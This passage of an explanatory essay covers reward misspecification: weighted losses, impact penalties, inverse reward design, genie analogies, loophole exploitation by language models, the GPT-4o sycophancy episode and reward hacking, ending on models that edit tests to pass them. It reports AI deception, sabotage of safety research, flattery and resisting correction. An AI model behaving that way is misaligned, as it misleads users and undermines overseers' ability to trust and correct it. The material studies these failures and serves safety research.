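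*Misaligned by Design* (2025), a working paper by four economists including Autor and Caplin, found that it did make a difference. They first used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with none. They then used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and emphasised the class hardest to recognise. Most tests gave one class 99 times the weight of any other, but one test weighted each X-ray class by its rarity. They trained every network five times and scored both methods on the weighted loss, which weighted training tries to minimise.

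| What the weights emphasise | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Rare classes on X-rays | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
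| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighted training on every task. On every task except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The final decisions improved less. On a score that gives extra credit for correctly identifying the emphasised class, adjustment raised the average from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, and left it unchanged for enlarged hearts and infiltration.

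If their outputs were not adjusted, though, networks trained without weights did worse on the weighted loss for pneumonia than networks trained with weights.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two incentives in a loss function, one to choose the right output given what the network has learned and one to learn to tell cases apart. Heavy weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 20% chance of pneumonia and half have an 80% chance, but the network cannot yet distinguish them and treats them all as having a 50% chance. Learning the difference would lower the average log loss by 0.19 with ordinary weights of 1 and 1. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same total and a ratio of 99 to 1, it would lower the loss by only 0.008, because the weighted network already gives outputs near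 100% for both kinds of patient.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. Pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images, so many of the probabilities that matter are probably very low. At such low probabilities, weighting does not weaken the incentive. Learning to separate patients with a 0.2% chance from those with a 1.8% chance lowers the loss by about 0.004 with either set of weights. Autor and colleagues note that weighting can even strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities.

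Heavy weights also make training noisier, because a few images count for so much. In CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images are cats, giving cats 99 times the weight of other images reduces the effective sample size to about 12% of the actual one. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, they argue, if it were true, unweighted training would give better results even without the adjustment. But unadjusted outputs estimate the chance of disease without accounting for the costs, so they would score badly on the weighted loss however much the network had learned.

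The finding may not apply equally to every task. Earlier work by three of the same authors on a simple yes-or-no version of the pneumonia task found only small effects in the same direction. Even when performance is the same, adjusting afterwards lets a hospital change the ratio without retraining the network. But this requires accurate probabilities. If the network outputs 0.5% for patients whose real chance is 2%, the 1% rule will miss them.

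The same arithmetic could have helped Google's photo software, though someone would first have had to realise that a label could be offensive. If wrongly applying an offensive label is 1,000 times as bad as leaving a photo unlabelled, the software should apply that label only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be correct.

Adjusting a model after training cannot replace every constraint imposed during training. A designer can often meet a single requirement on how many cases a model flags by moving its threshold. But moving the threshold gives little control over which individual decisions change from one model to the next, so Goh and colleagues constrained this churn during training.

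### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

The designer of the box-carrying robot never thought of the vase, so could not have added a term for it. One response is to penalise change in general. The robot then maximises its reward minus a weight times its impact on the room.

Impact is hard to define without listing everything that matters. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known measures. Relative reachability penalises actions that make other states of the world harder to reach. Breaking the vase has a large penalty because the robot can never get back to a room with an intact vase, while moving a chair has a small one because the robot can put it back. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the robot could achieve a set of extra goals that it isn't pursuing. The idea is that an action that greatly affects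 many of these goals probably affects the real goal too.

Both measures need a baseline, a state of the world to compare with. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains that the starting state is a poor choice because it can penalise the robot for changes it did not cause. If a child moves a chair, for example, the robot would have a reason to put it back. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that inaction carries no penalty and the robot isn't penalised repeatedly for the same action.

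The designer also has to set the weight of the impact penalty. The robot breaks the vase if the weight is too low and never moves if it is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use and offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but the designer still needs a score that captures the harm.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) reports that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, where a program moves between squares on a board. The measures require the system to observe the state of the world, but an agent on the open internet can see only a small part of what it affects.

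Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which limiting a system's impact works perfectly. In their model, optimising an incomplete objective drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. The system must instead hold every omitted attribute exactly constant, and the objective must assign the remaining attributes the same value as the person does. Any gain on the objective is then an equal gain in the person's utility.

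This prevents harm but can also prevent progress. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and holding them there uses 98 of the 100 units of the resource. Revenue and engagement quality already use the remaining two units optimally, so utility stays at 16, although 20 was possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

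### Revising the objective as the system runs

A designer who cannot write everything down in advance can watch the system and change its objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then issues a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the system off.

Revision alone guarantees nothing. Between two revisions, the system could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. In the worst case, the best a person can do is switch it off immediately. To guarantee an improvement, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further conditions:

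- The system is efficient, so that it reduces an omitted attribute only to make room for the attributes in its objective.
- The objective contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of the resource.
- The system changes the world only slightly between revisions.
- The system does not prevent the person from changing its objective.

In the recommender, revenue and engagement quality start low, so a little of the resource spent on either adds a lot of utility, and both belong in the first objective. Suppose the system increases them by reducing only diversity. Utility rises until these three attributes are all at about 4.1, reaching 19.4 with well-being still at 7. All three now qualify equally for an objective that can include only two, so the guarantee no longer holds.

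Combining revision with an impact limit reaches the optimum. At each revision, the person includes only the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of the resource, and the system holds the others constant. In this case, the system would give up some well-being to raise revenue, then some to raise engagement quality, and so on until all four attributes reached 5.

These results require the designer to see every attribute and know its value at each revision, even though the written objective can include only some of them. But the recommender's designers left out well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, and the combined method requires them to include it in the objective.

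Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, test a version of revision that asks people to compare behaviour instead of measuring what is missing. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few expert demonstrations.
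3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Learn a correction from the answers and add it to the original reward.

Many corrections could explain the same answers, so the method favours one that leaves the reward unchanged where it already ranked the runs correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it tries to lower the reward for the worse run before raising it for the better one. This suits cases such as the boat race, where the written reward overvalued bad behaviour.

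The researchers tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing like those in Pan and colleagues' experiment, and in a small game about watering tomatoes, where the agent could visit a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered. In all four settings, the corrected rewards led to better policies than the reference policy. The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward entirely from people's preferences, and generally needed fewer comparisons.

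This is good evidence that a flawed reward can be worth repairing instead of discarding, but the researchers generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people. Each answer compared two complete runs, and a run in the insulin simulation lasts 5,760 steps. A real doctor might struggle to make that comparison or might overlook the same things as the person who wrote the reward. The results also eventually got worse when the researchers optimised the corrected insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair.

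### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers revise a loss function only after people see bad behaviour, they will be too late to prevent a catastrophic first mistake. Another approach is to design the system to treat its reward as uncertain in unfamiliar situations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the underlying problem as specification uncertainty. A designer with little time to write down their preferences is unsure which formula represents them, even if they could work it out eventually.

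Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true reward r* writes the reward r is proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour that r produces in training)

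where β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

Their main example is a robot that travels over dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thought of lava, so the written reward gives it a value of 0. Since there was no lava in training, values of −100, 0 and +100 would all have produced the same behaviour, and the written reward is no evidence for one over another. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves four steps, each worth one point. Taken literally, the written reward favours the shortcut by 4 points. But if lava is worth −100, the worst of the three values, the shortcut loses 96 points, so a cautious robot goes around.

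The caution is essential because if the robot considered rewards of −100 and +100 equally likely and maximised its expected reward, the two would cancel out and it would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst of the plausible rewards.

They tested this in simulated grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The robot entered lava less often than one that maximized the reward as written, even when it had no lava detector and relied on 50 raw measurements of each square. The task became much harder when the reward depended on a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

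A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises. The researchers point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, like the baseline of an impact measure, and the choice of reference point affects how well the robot performs.

The method still requires a lot from the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the system needs to be told which rewards the designer could have written, how each would have made it behave, and what environment the designer had in mind. It also needs a prior, which gives an initial probability to each candidate for the true reward. If no candidate resembles the true reward, the method cannot find it.

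Inverse reward design can also lead to the wrong conclusion when a designer leaves something out of the reward. If the box-carrying robot trained in an empty room, it would be unsure about vases and avoid them. But if it broke vases in training and the designer kept the reward anyway, the method would treat this as evidence that vases don't matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that inverse reward design assumes the written reward produces nearly optimal behaviour, which isn't true in their simulations. The method is therefore better suited to cases where the reward worked in training but the robot later encounters something new.

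In a related approach, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, without trying to infer the true reward itself. This guards against more kinds of error than trusting a single formula does. But the designer has to decide how strong a correlation to assume, and cannot calculate it from the proxy alone.

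## Is a learning system like a genie that grants wishes literally?

Every repair in the previous section still required the designer to supply something, such as a limit on complaints, a list of rewards they might have written, or a minimum correlation between the proxy and the goal. Writers on AI often compare the designer to a person who makes a wish, adds one condition after another, and still gets something terrible.

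### From Midas to the bottle factory

King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, applied similar tales to machines and added a modern one about a factory:

| Story | Request | Result | What the request leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
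| King Midas | turn whatever I touch to gold | his food turns to gold | exceptions, such as food |
| The sorcerer's apprentice | a broom should carry water | the boy nearly drowns | when to stop |
| The monkey's paw | £200 | the money is compensation for the death of the wisher's son | how the money may arrive |
| The bottle factory | maximum productivity | unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner | whether anyone is buying |

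Wiener warns that people should make certain a machine's purpose is what they truly want, and not just something that resembles it. His warning applies when the machine acts too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to step in, a condition that people often forget. The apprentice might have found the spell to stop the broom in his master's books, but he could have drowned first. The factory owner finds out six months too late. If either had noticed in time, the wrong purpose would have caused only minor trouble.

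Wiener describes all his tales as based on literal-minded magic, but the one from the *Arabian Nights* doesn't fit. A fisherman opens a sealed vessel and finds a genie who has vowed to kill him, so the danger doesn't come from how he words a wish. In a 1949 passage quoted in the magazine Vice, Wiener also warned that the genie would not willingly go back into the bottle and might not be well disposed to us. A complete wish would make a literal genie safe, but it would not protect people from a hostile one.

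The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a good objection to the fisherman's genie but a weaker one against the apprentice's broom, which has no ambitions and just keeps carrying water.

### The Outcome Pump

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, removes the psychology altogether. He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which is not sentient and contains a tiny time machine. The user gives each possible outcome a chance r of making time reset. Only histories without a reset ever happen, so the pump changes the chances as follows:

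chance with the pump ∝ chance without the pump × (1 − r)

Suppose a device discards an outcome and tries again with probability r. If r is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin will end up tails with odds of 99 to 1. To maximise a quantity, the user makes r fall as the quantity rises.

In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The pump does not accept English, so the user picks out her body using a photograph and sets r to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

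The outcome depends on the strength of the pump. As an invented example, suppose that without the pump, firefighters would have a 1 in 100 chance of saving her and the gas main would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding, so rescue starts out 1,000 times as likely. The explosion moves her further, so it has a higher value of 1 − r. With a weak pump, that value might be 100 times as high as for rescue, and rescue would still be the favourite by 10 to 1. With a strong pump, it might be 10,000 times as high, and the explosion would be the favourite by 10 to 1, so the same wish would probably kill her.

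The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every setting automatically gives a reset chance of almost 1 to any future in which the user presses it. This is meant to rule out futures that the user would regret, but pressing the button is only a proxy for regret. If a burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the button, that future scores as well as one in which they have no wish to press it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a guarantee for revising an objective, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the system never prevents the person from changing its objective.

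Suppose the user tries again and forbids explosions. This time the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid that too, but Yudkowsky argues that adding prohibitions like this turns the wish into a giant table of the user's judgements of every possible future. The user wants her alive, unburnt and not traumatised. They would accept the death of the family dog if necessary, but would prefer to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepts that a complete description of these judgements is finite, but he expects it to be long.

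He also explains why the original wish sounds safe. A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, because people don't consider plans they would find abhorrent. He cites some early biologists who thought only of solutions they would have used themselves, and so expected selection for small populations to lead animals to restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

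Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argues that no wish made to a powerful genie is safe unless the genie shares all the standards by which the wisher would judge the result, in which case the wisher hardly needs to say anything. He sets aside genies that are not very powerful or intelligent.

The conclusion is too strong for many real systems. A firefighter can carry your mother out of a building while disagreeing with you about the moral worth of chimpanzees, one of the questions on Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can predict which values will matter for the genie's route. That is convincing for a device that can choose almost any physically possible future, but much less so for the library's model, which can only reorder a list of phone calls.

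The essay also does not prove that there are only two kinds of powerful genie. A powerful genie might stay close to what firefighters normally do, as in the limit that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, or ask before trying anything unusual. It would need to recognise unusual actions, which is less demanding than sharing a whole morality.

### How the story fits the three gaps

| Gap | Closest match in the story | Fit |
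|---|---|---|
| Omitted consideration | the wish does not mention that the mother should survive | close |
| Variable | distance from the building represents rescue | partial |
| Population | none, since the pump acts on the right mother in the right building | very poor |

The story fits cases where a goal omits something that matters. The pump can sacrifice anything the wish leaves out, just as the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices diversity and well-being.

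The genie comparison fits the variable gap less well. The user chooses distance because the pump can measure it, much as a hospital chooses spending because it appears in the bills. But the hospital's algorithm did not satisfy its objective in a bizarre way. The harm was a pattern across thousands of patients that nobody could see in any one case. People in fairy tales usually discover at once that a wish has gone wrong, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues needed laboratory results to find this harm.

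A genie can illustrate a population gap only if it learns from examples. Suppose its examples were a hundred bungalow fires in which climbing out of the window always worked. At a fire on the tenth floor, it could kill the mother even if the wish were perfect. Wiener comes closer to this problem when he points out that a machine for fighting a nuclear war could not learn from real ones, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match the country's interests, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. The population is wrong because the machine trains on games instead of real wars, and the variable is wrong because the points don't measure the country's interests.

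The analogy also assumes that the genie grants the wish as stated. Many learning systems fail to meet their stated objective, because they fit the data badly or because training produces behaviour that the objective would not reward. For example, the agent that followed the wrong player around the coloured spheres was accumulating negative reward. Someone relying only on the analogy would check the wording of the objective and miss such failures.

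### Misunderstanding on purpose

Ullman and Bridgers (2024), in *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses*, a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, instead describe a genie that understands the wish and chooses to misread it. They compare it to a tenant who is asked to do some weeding and pulls out three weeds, and to a child who is told to put a tablet down and goes on watching it on the table. Both understood the request. People normally work out a speaker's goal from ambiguous words so easily that they notice only when someone refuses to cooperate.

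*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) lists four requirements for exploiting a loophole in this way, based on research with children. The agent must represent its own goal, infer the other person's goal, recognise that the two conflict, and recognise that the request is ambiguous. Neither the Outcome Pump nor the boat-racing agent meets any of the last three requirements. However, some language models in the paper's experiments inferred the user's intent correctly and still exploited the loophole when they had a conflicting goal.

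| | Genie that misreads on purpose | Optimiser with a written objective |
|---|---|---|
| Does it infer what the person meant? | yes | no |
| How does it choose? | it looks for a reading that suits it | it looks for the highest score |
| What does another caveat do? | offers another loophole | rules out some outcomes, leaving the best-scoring of the rest |
| Does "you know what I mean" help? | it can | no |

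This difference matters most when the designer adds caveats. Ullman and Bridgers argue that a long list of them will not stop a genie that is determined to misunderstand. An optimiser isn't trying to misunderstand, so once the designer forbids the worst exploit, the next-best score may come from something harmless, or even from the intended behaviour. In the Outcome Pump story it comes from another fatal accident, but the author chose that outcome. Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can typically fix known cases of reward hacking by changing the objective, which would be surprising if the systems were looking for ways to thwart them.

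The usual explanation for bad objectives is that designers cannot foresee every consequence of a proxy. Ullman and Bridgers suggest another, which is that designers often fail to notice they have stated a different goal. An engineer who reads a loss function infers the purpose behind it, as people do with any request, so the formula seems to express that purpose. For example, a colleague who reads "points for hitting targets along the course" will probably think of winning the race. Most machines make no such inference from a loss function, although inverse reward design is meant to add one.

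This suggests an easy check: give the formula to someone who doesn't know what it is for and ask what behaviour would score highest. But the commentary relies on examples and does not measure how often designers make this mistake. The two explanations are also compatible, since the user of the Outcome Pump both fails to notice that distance is not the same as rescue and fails to foresee the gas explosion.

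### Proxies that fail without anyone's intent

The commentary responds to a general theory of such failures, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024). The paper opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents one cent for each rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began breeding rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

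John and colleagues describe many cases in the same four terms. A regulator has a goal, and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy:

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | colonial government | fewer rats | residents | tails delivered |
| Choosing a mate | peahens | fit offspring | peacocks | plumage |
| Addiction | the brain's system for setting priorities | the person's well-being | neural representations of actions | dopamine signals |
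| Machine learning | the AI architecture | success by ethical means | possible strategies | objective function |

Regulators rely on proxies because they often cannot observe the goal directly (Hanoi could not run a continuous census of rats), they cannot predict every consequence of what they reward, and they need a single scale for ranking the options.

According to the theory, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy affects what happens to the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. For example, if catching a wild rat takes an hour and breeding one takes ten minutes of work, a resident who is paid by the tail can earn six times as much per hour by breeding rats.

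This pressure does not guarantee failure. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt if it does so for too long, which limits how far the proxy can drift. John and colleagues also expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, but they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

Exploiting a flawed goal doesn't require a devious agent. The rat breeders acted deliberately, but peacocks don't plan their plumage, and a neural representation of an action cannot scheme. In machine learning, the "agents" are possible strategies, and gradient descent strengthens the ones that lower the loss, whether or not anything in the system represents the designer's purpose.

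In their response to the commentaries, John and colleagues agree with Ullman and Bridgers that appealing to common ground can help when people misunderstand on purpose. But they are reluctant to count spoken requests as proxies, because they want to limit the theory to quantities that a system can push up or down. A loss function is such a quantity, so their theory describes training better than the loophole account does. The loophole account is more relevant when someone gives an English instruction to a system that can understand it.

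The response also distinguishes open failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with, from closed failure, where the proxy gets worse because agents are rewarded or selected for it. The health-cost algorithm looks like open failure, since spending misrepresented need before anyone used it to choose patients. The Hanoi scheme was closed failure, and so is the Outcome Pump, because distance from a burning building is a fairly good sign of safety until something starts maximising it. John and colleagues point out that relying more heavily on the proxy may help in open failure but tends to make closed failure worse.

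### Understanding a wish and acting on it

A common objection to these stories is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know that nobody wants their mother blown out of a building. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online post, explains why this does not reassure Yudkowsky. He imagines a superintelligent AI that is given the goal "make humans happy" and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI listens to people's protests and understands that its programmers now consider the goal a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to do what they intended.

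Programmers who tried to give the system the goal of doing what they mean would have to write that goal into the first version, before the system was clever enough to interpret it or help define it. If their criteria for "what we mean" were slightly wrong, the system would follow the wrong criteria, even after it could recognize the error. This argument assumes that the system has an explicit goal from the start and acquires its understanding later.

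Language models acquired much of their understanding early. By 2023, GPT-4 could usually tell what people meant by an instruction and act on that meaning instead of the literal words. Some writers on AI safety concluded that part of the old worry had become weaker. Their argument separates three things that a designer might want:

- **Understanding:** the system can predict what people would consider good.
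- **A usable standard:** people can ask the system about an outcome and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's.
- **Motivation:** the system reliably acts to bring about good outcomes, even when it is powerful.

The optimists accept that nobody expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, but they claim that earlier writers did expect a usable standard to be hard to obtain. Those writers had warned, for example, that a formula for getting a broom to fill a cauldron would leave out most of what its owner cared about. If people can now get a decent judgement by asking a language model, they don't have to write the formula by hand. The optimists think this should make everyone somewhat more hopeful, though they do not say that motivation is a solved problem.

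In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky replies that people have misrepresented it. He says he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human values, and that the essay's example, the Outcome Pump, is not an AI. He says the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters for what developers must get an AI to want, not for what it can predict. His reading fits the essay, since the Outcome Pump understands nothing. But the optimists also have a point, because much of the essay concerns the endless exceptions that a wisher would have to write down, and a learned judge can supply many of those without a list.

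Other sceptics argue that a source of good moral answers does not by itself make a powerful AI safe. A short program could telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would be enough. They also argue that answering moral questions as well as an ordinary person is much easier than identifying something that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as possible. A judge, human or machine, that is right about 999 plans in every 1,000 would be excellent for everyday advice, but an optimiser that searched a million plans could choose one that the judge got wrong, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of picking the highest score.

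This problem affects a system that searches for the plan with the highest rating, which a language model answering a request is not necessarily doing. The genie analogy can therefore apply differently to training and to the finished model. Training is literal in that it favours whatever scores well on the written reward, regardless of what the designer meant. The resulting model may still interpret its users' requests sensibly, even if the developer's reward left something out.

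Another reply is that good behaviour from weak systems was always to be expected. On this view, an AI with slightly wrong goals may behave better as it becomes more capable, until it can gain from doing something its designers would hate. Optimists answer that present models don't seem to be waiting for such an opportunity. The models generally allow people to shut them down, and they did not develop long-term goals just from learning what an off-switch is. Optimists also ask anyone who says that a model merely predicts human preferences, without sharing them, to name an observation that would distinguish the two.

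The two sides attach different weight to the same possible observations:

| Observation | What optimists would conclude | What sceptics would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Models judge everyday moral questions as well as people do | a usable standard is easier to get than expected | little, because they expected this |
| By 2028, people can still make some kind of moral judgement that models cannot | their case is weaker | little, because they are not disputing that models can match ordinary people |
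| Models still accept correction after becoming much better at pursuing long-term goals | their prediction was right | some reassurance, unless the models are still too weak to gain by resisting |
| Nobody can talk a model out of its limits, even without separate filters | models hold to their values robustly | for at least one sceptic, a reason to be more hopeful |
| A model trained only on text from before 1990 works out that a superintelligence should be pointed at human values indirectly | models can reason deeply about values | some evidence of original thought, but not that the model's own values are safe to optimise |

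The third observation is the most informative, because the optimists made predictions in advance. One predicted that models would remain about as easy to correct over the next few years, as they became more agentic and developers used 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power. A sceptic thought that prompting and imperfect training probably would not be enough for much more agentic systems, but doubted that the two predictions would differ observably before it was too late to fix a mistake.

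## Do language models trained on human judgement still miss what designers want?

The language models in that dispute learn in stages. In pretraining, a neural network predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The loss at each point is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. This loss does not depend on whether the text is true or useful.

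Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the company's method for ChatGPT. The network first imitates example responses that people or other models have written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then writes its own responses, several reward signals score them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes three main sources of reward, each with its own weakness:

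| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | which of two responses a person prefers | faults behind an authoritative tone or neat formatting |
| AI ratings | which response another model prefers | whatever the judging model overlooks |
| Automatic checks | whether code passes its tests, or an answer matches the key | how the model got there |

Nobody can rate every response by hand during training, so developers use a sample of human ratings to train a second network, the reward model. It gives each response a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

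1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If three-quarters of raters prefer A to B, their best-fitting scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The assistant then learns to maximise its average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

### Whose ratings count?

Suppose that 60% of raters like blunt comments on their writing and 40% like gentle ones. If requests don't reveal which kind of person is asking, the best-fitting score for blunt comments is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the assistant starts out giving both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy for this objective multiplies the odds of a blunt comment by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the assistant is blunt 98% of the time. If 60% of raters preferred gentle comments instead, it would be gentle 98% of the time.

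The example shows that a modest difference in who does the rating can reverse the behaviour every user gets, although real training does not reach the exact optimum and requests often contain clues about the person. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only measure the 60% more precisely.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are available to far more people than could be hired as raters, but only some users click them. The ratings are again selective labels, because they leave out users who give up on an answer without clicking.

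People can also differ consistently in what they consider a good label, as the four annotators in Chew and colleagues' study seemed to. But a study that small cannot show how much a model would change if its ratings came from people in another country or profession.

AI ratings replace the crowd of raters with a single judge. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a small OpenAI model to decide whether programs cheated on coding tests, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. That is fairly good agreement, but the question was mostly factual, so the result is weak evidence about how closely an AI judge would match people on tone or politics.

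Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). Most of the papers did not define values and relied on preferences instead. The reviewers worry that as developers replace human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges, people will have fewer ways to contest the values a model learns.

Representative raters can still be given unrepresentative cases to judge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Models that had learned to exploit their tests also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

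### Approval in place of quality

A rating records whether someone liked a response, which is a proxy for whether the response was good. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of training for approval producing behaviour the designers did not want. By the company's account, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

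The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in the primary signal itself:

| | Primary signal | User feedback | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
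|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank response | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Flattering response | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The flattering response scores higher once user feedback has more than about 43% of the weight. Even if each signal was sensible to measure, the fault would still be in the objective.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks had much the same weakness as its reward. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

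The trial users and the expert testers judged the same model, and some of the experts noticed a problem that the users' ratings did not reveal. One likely reason is that users rate a response before they see its consequences. A user whose poor business plan is praised may click thumbs-up the same day and lose money months later. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison found "relatively thin", OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison 2025).

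The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Fortune (2025) mentions that the model's standing instructions may also have contributed. A hacker claimed to have extracted the versions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could have encouraged flattery.

A narrower reward can encourage odd habits that designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to give higher scores to responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many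 mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, though the reward had never applied to them. OpenAI thinks part of the cause was a loop in which it reused model-written responses, including some that mentioned goblins, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It removed the reward and filtered the examples, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too. The harm was trivial, but a proxy that was slightly wrong on a small share of traffic had changed the model's behaviour in general, and OpenAI needed months to trace the cause.

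### Passing the tests in place of solving the problem

Persuasive writing can raise a language model's ratings, but it can't make a broken program pass software tests, so tests seem safer. However, a model with access to the test code can still pass by changing the tests.

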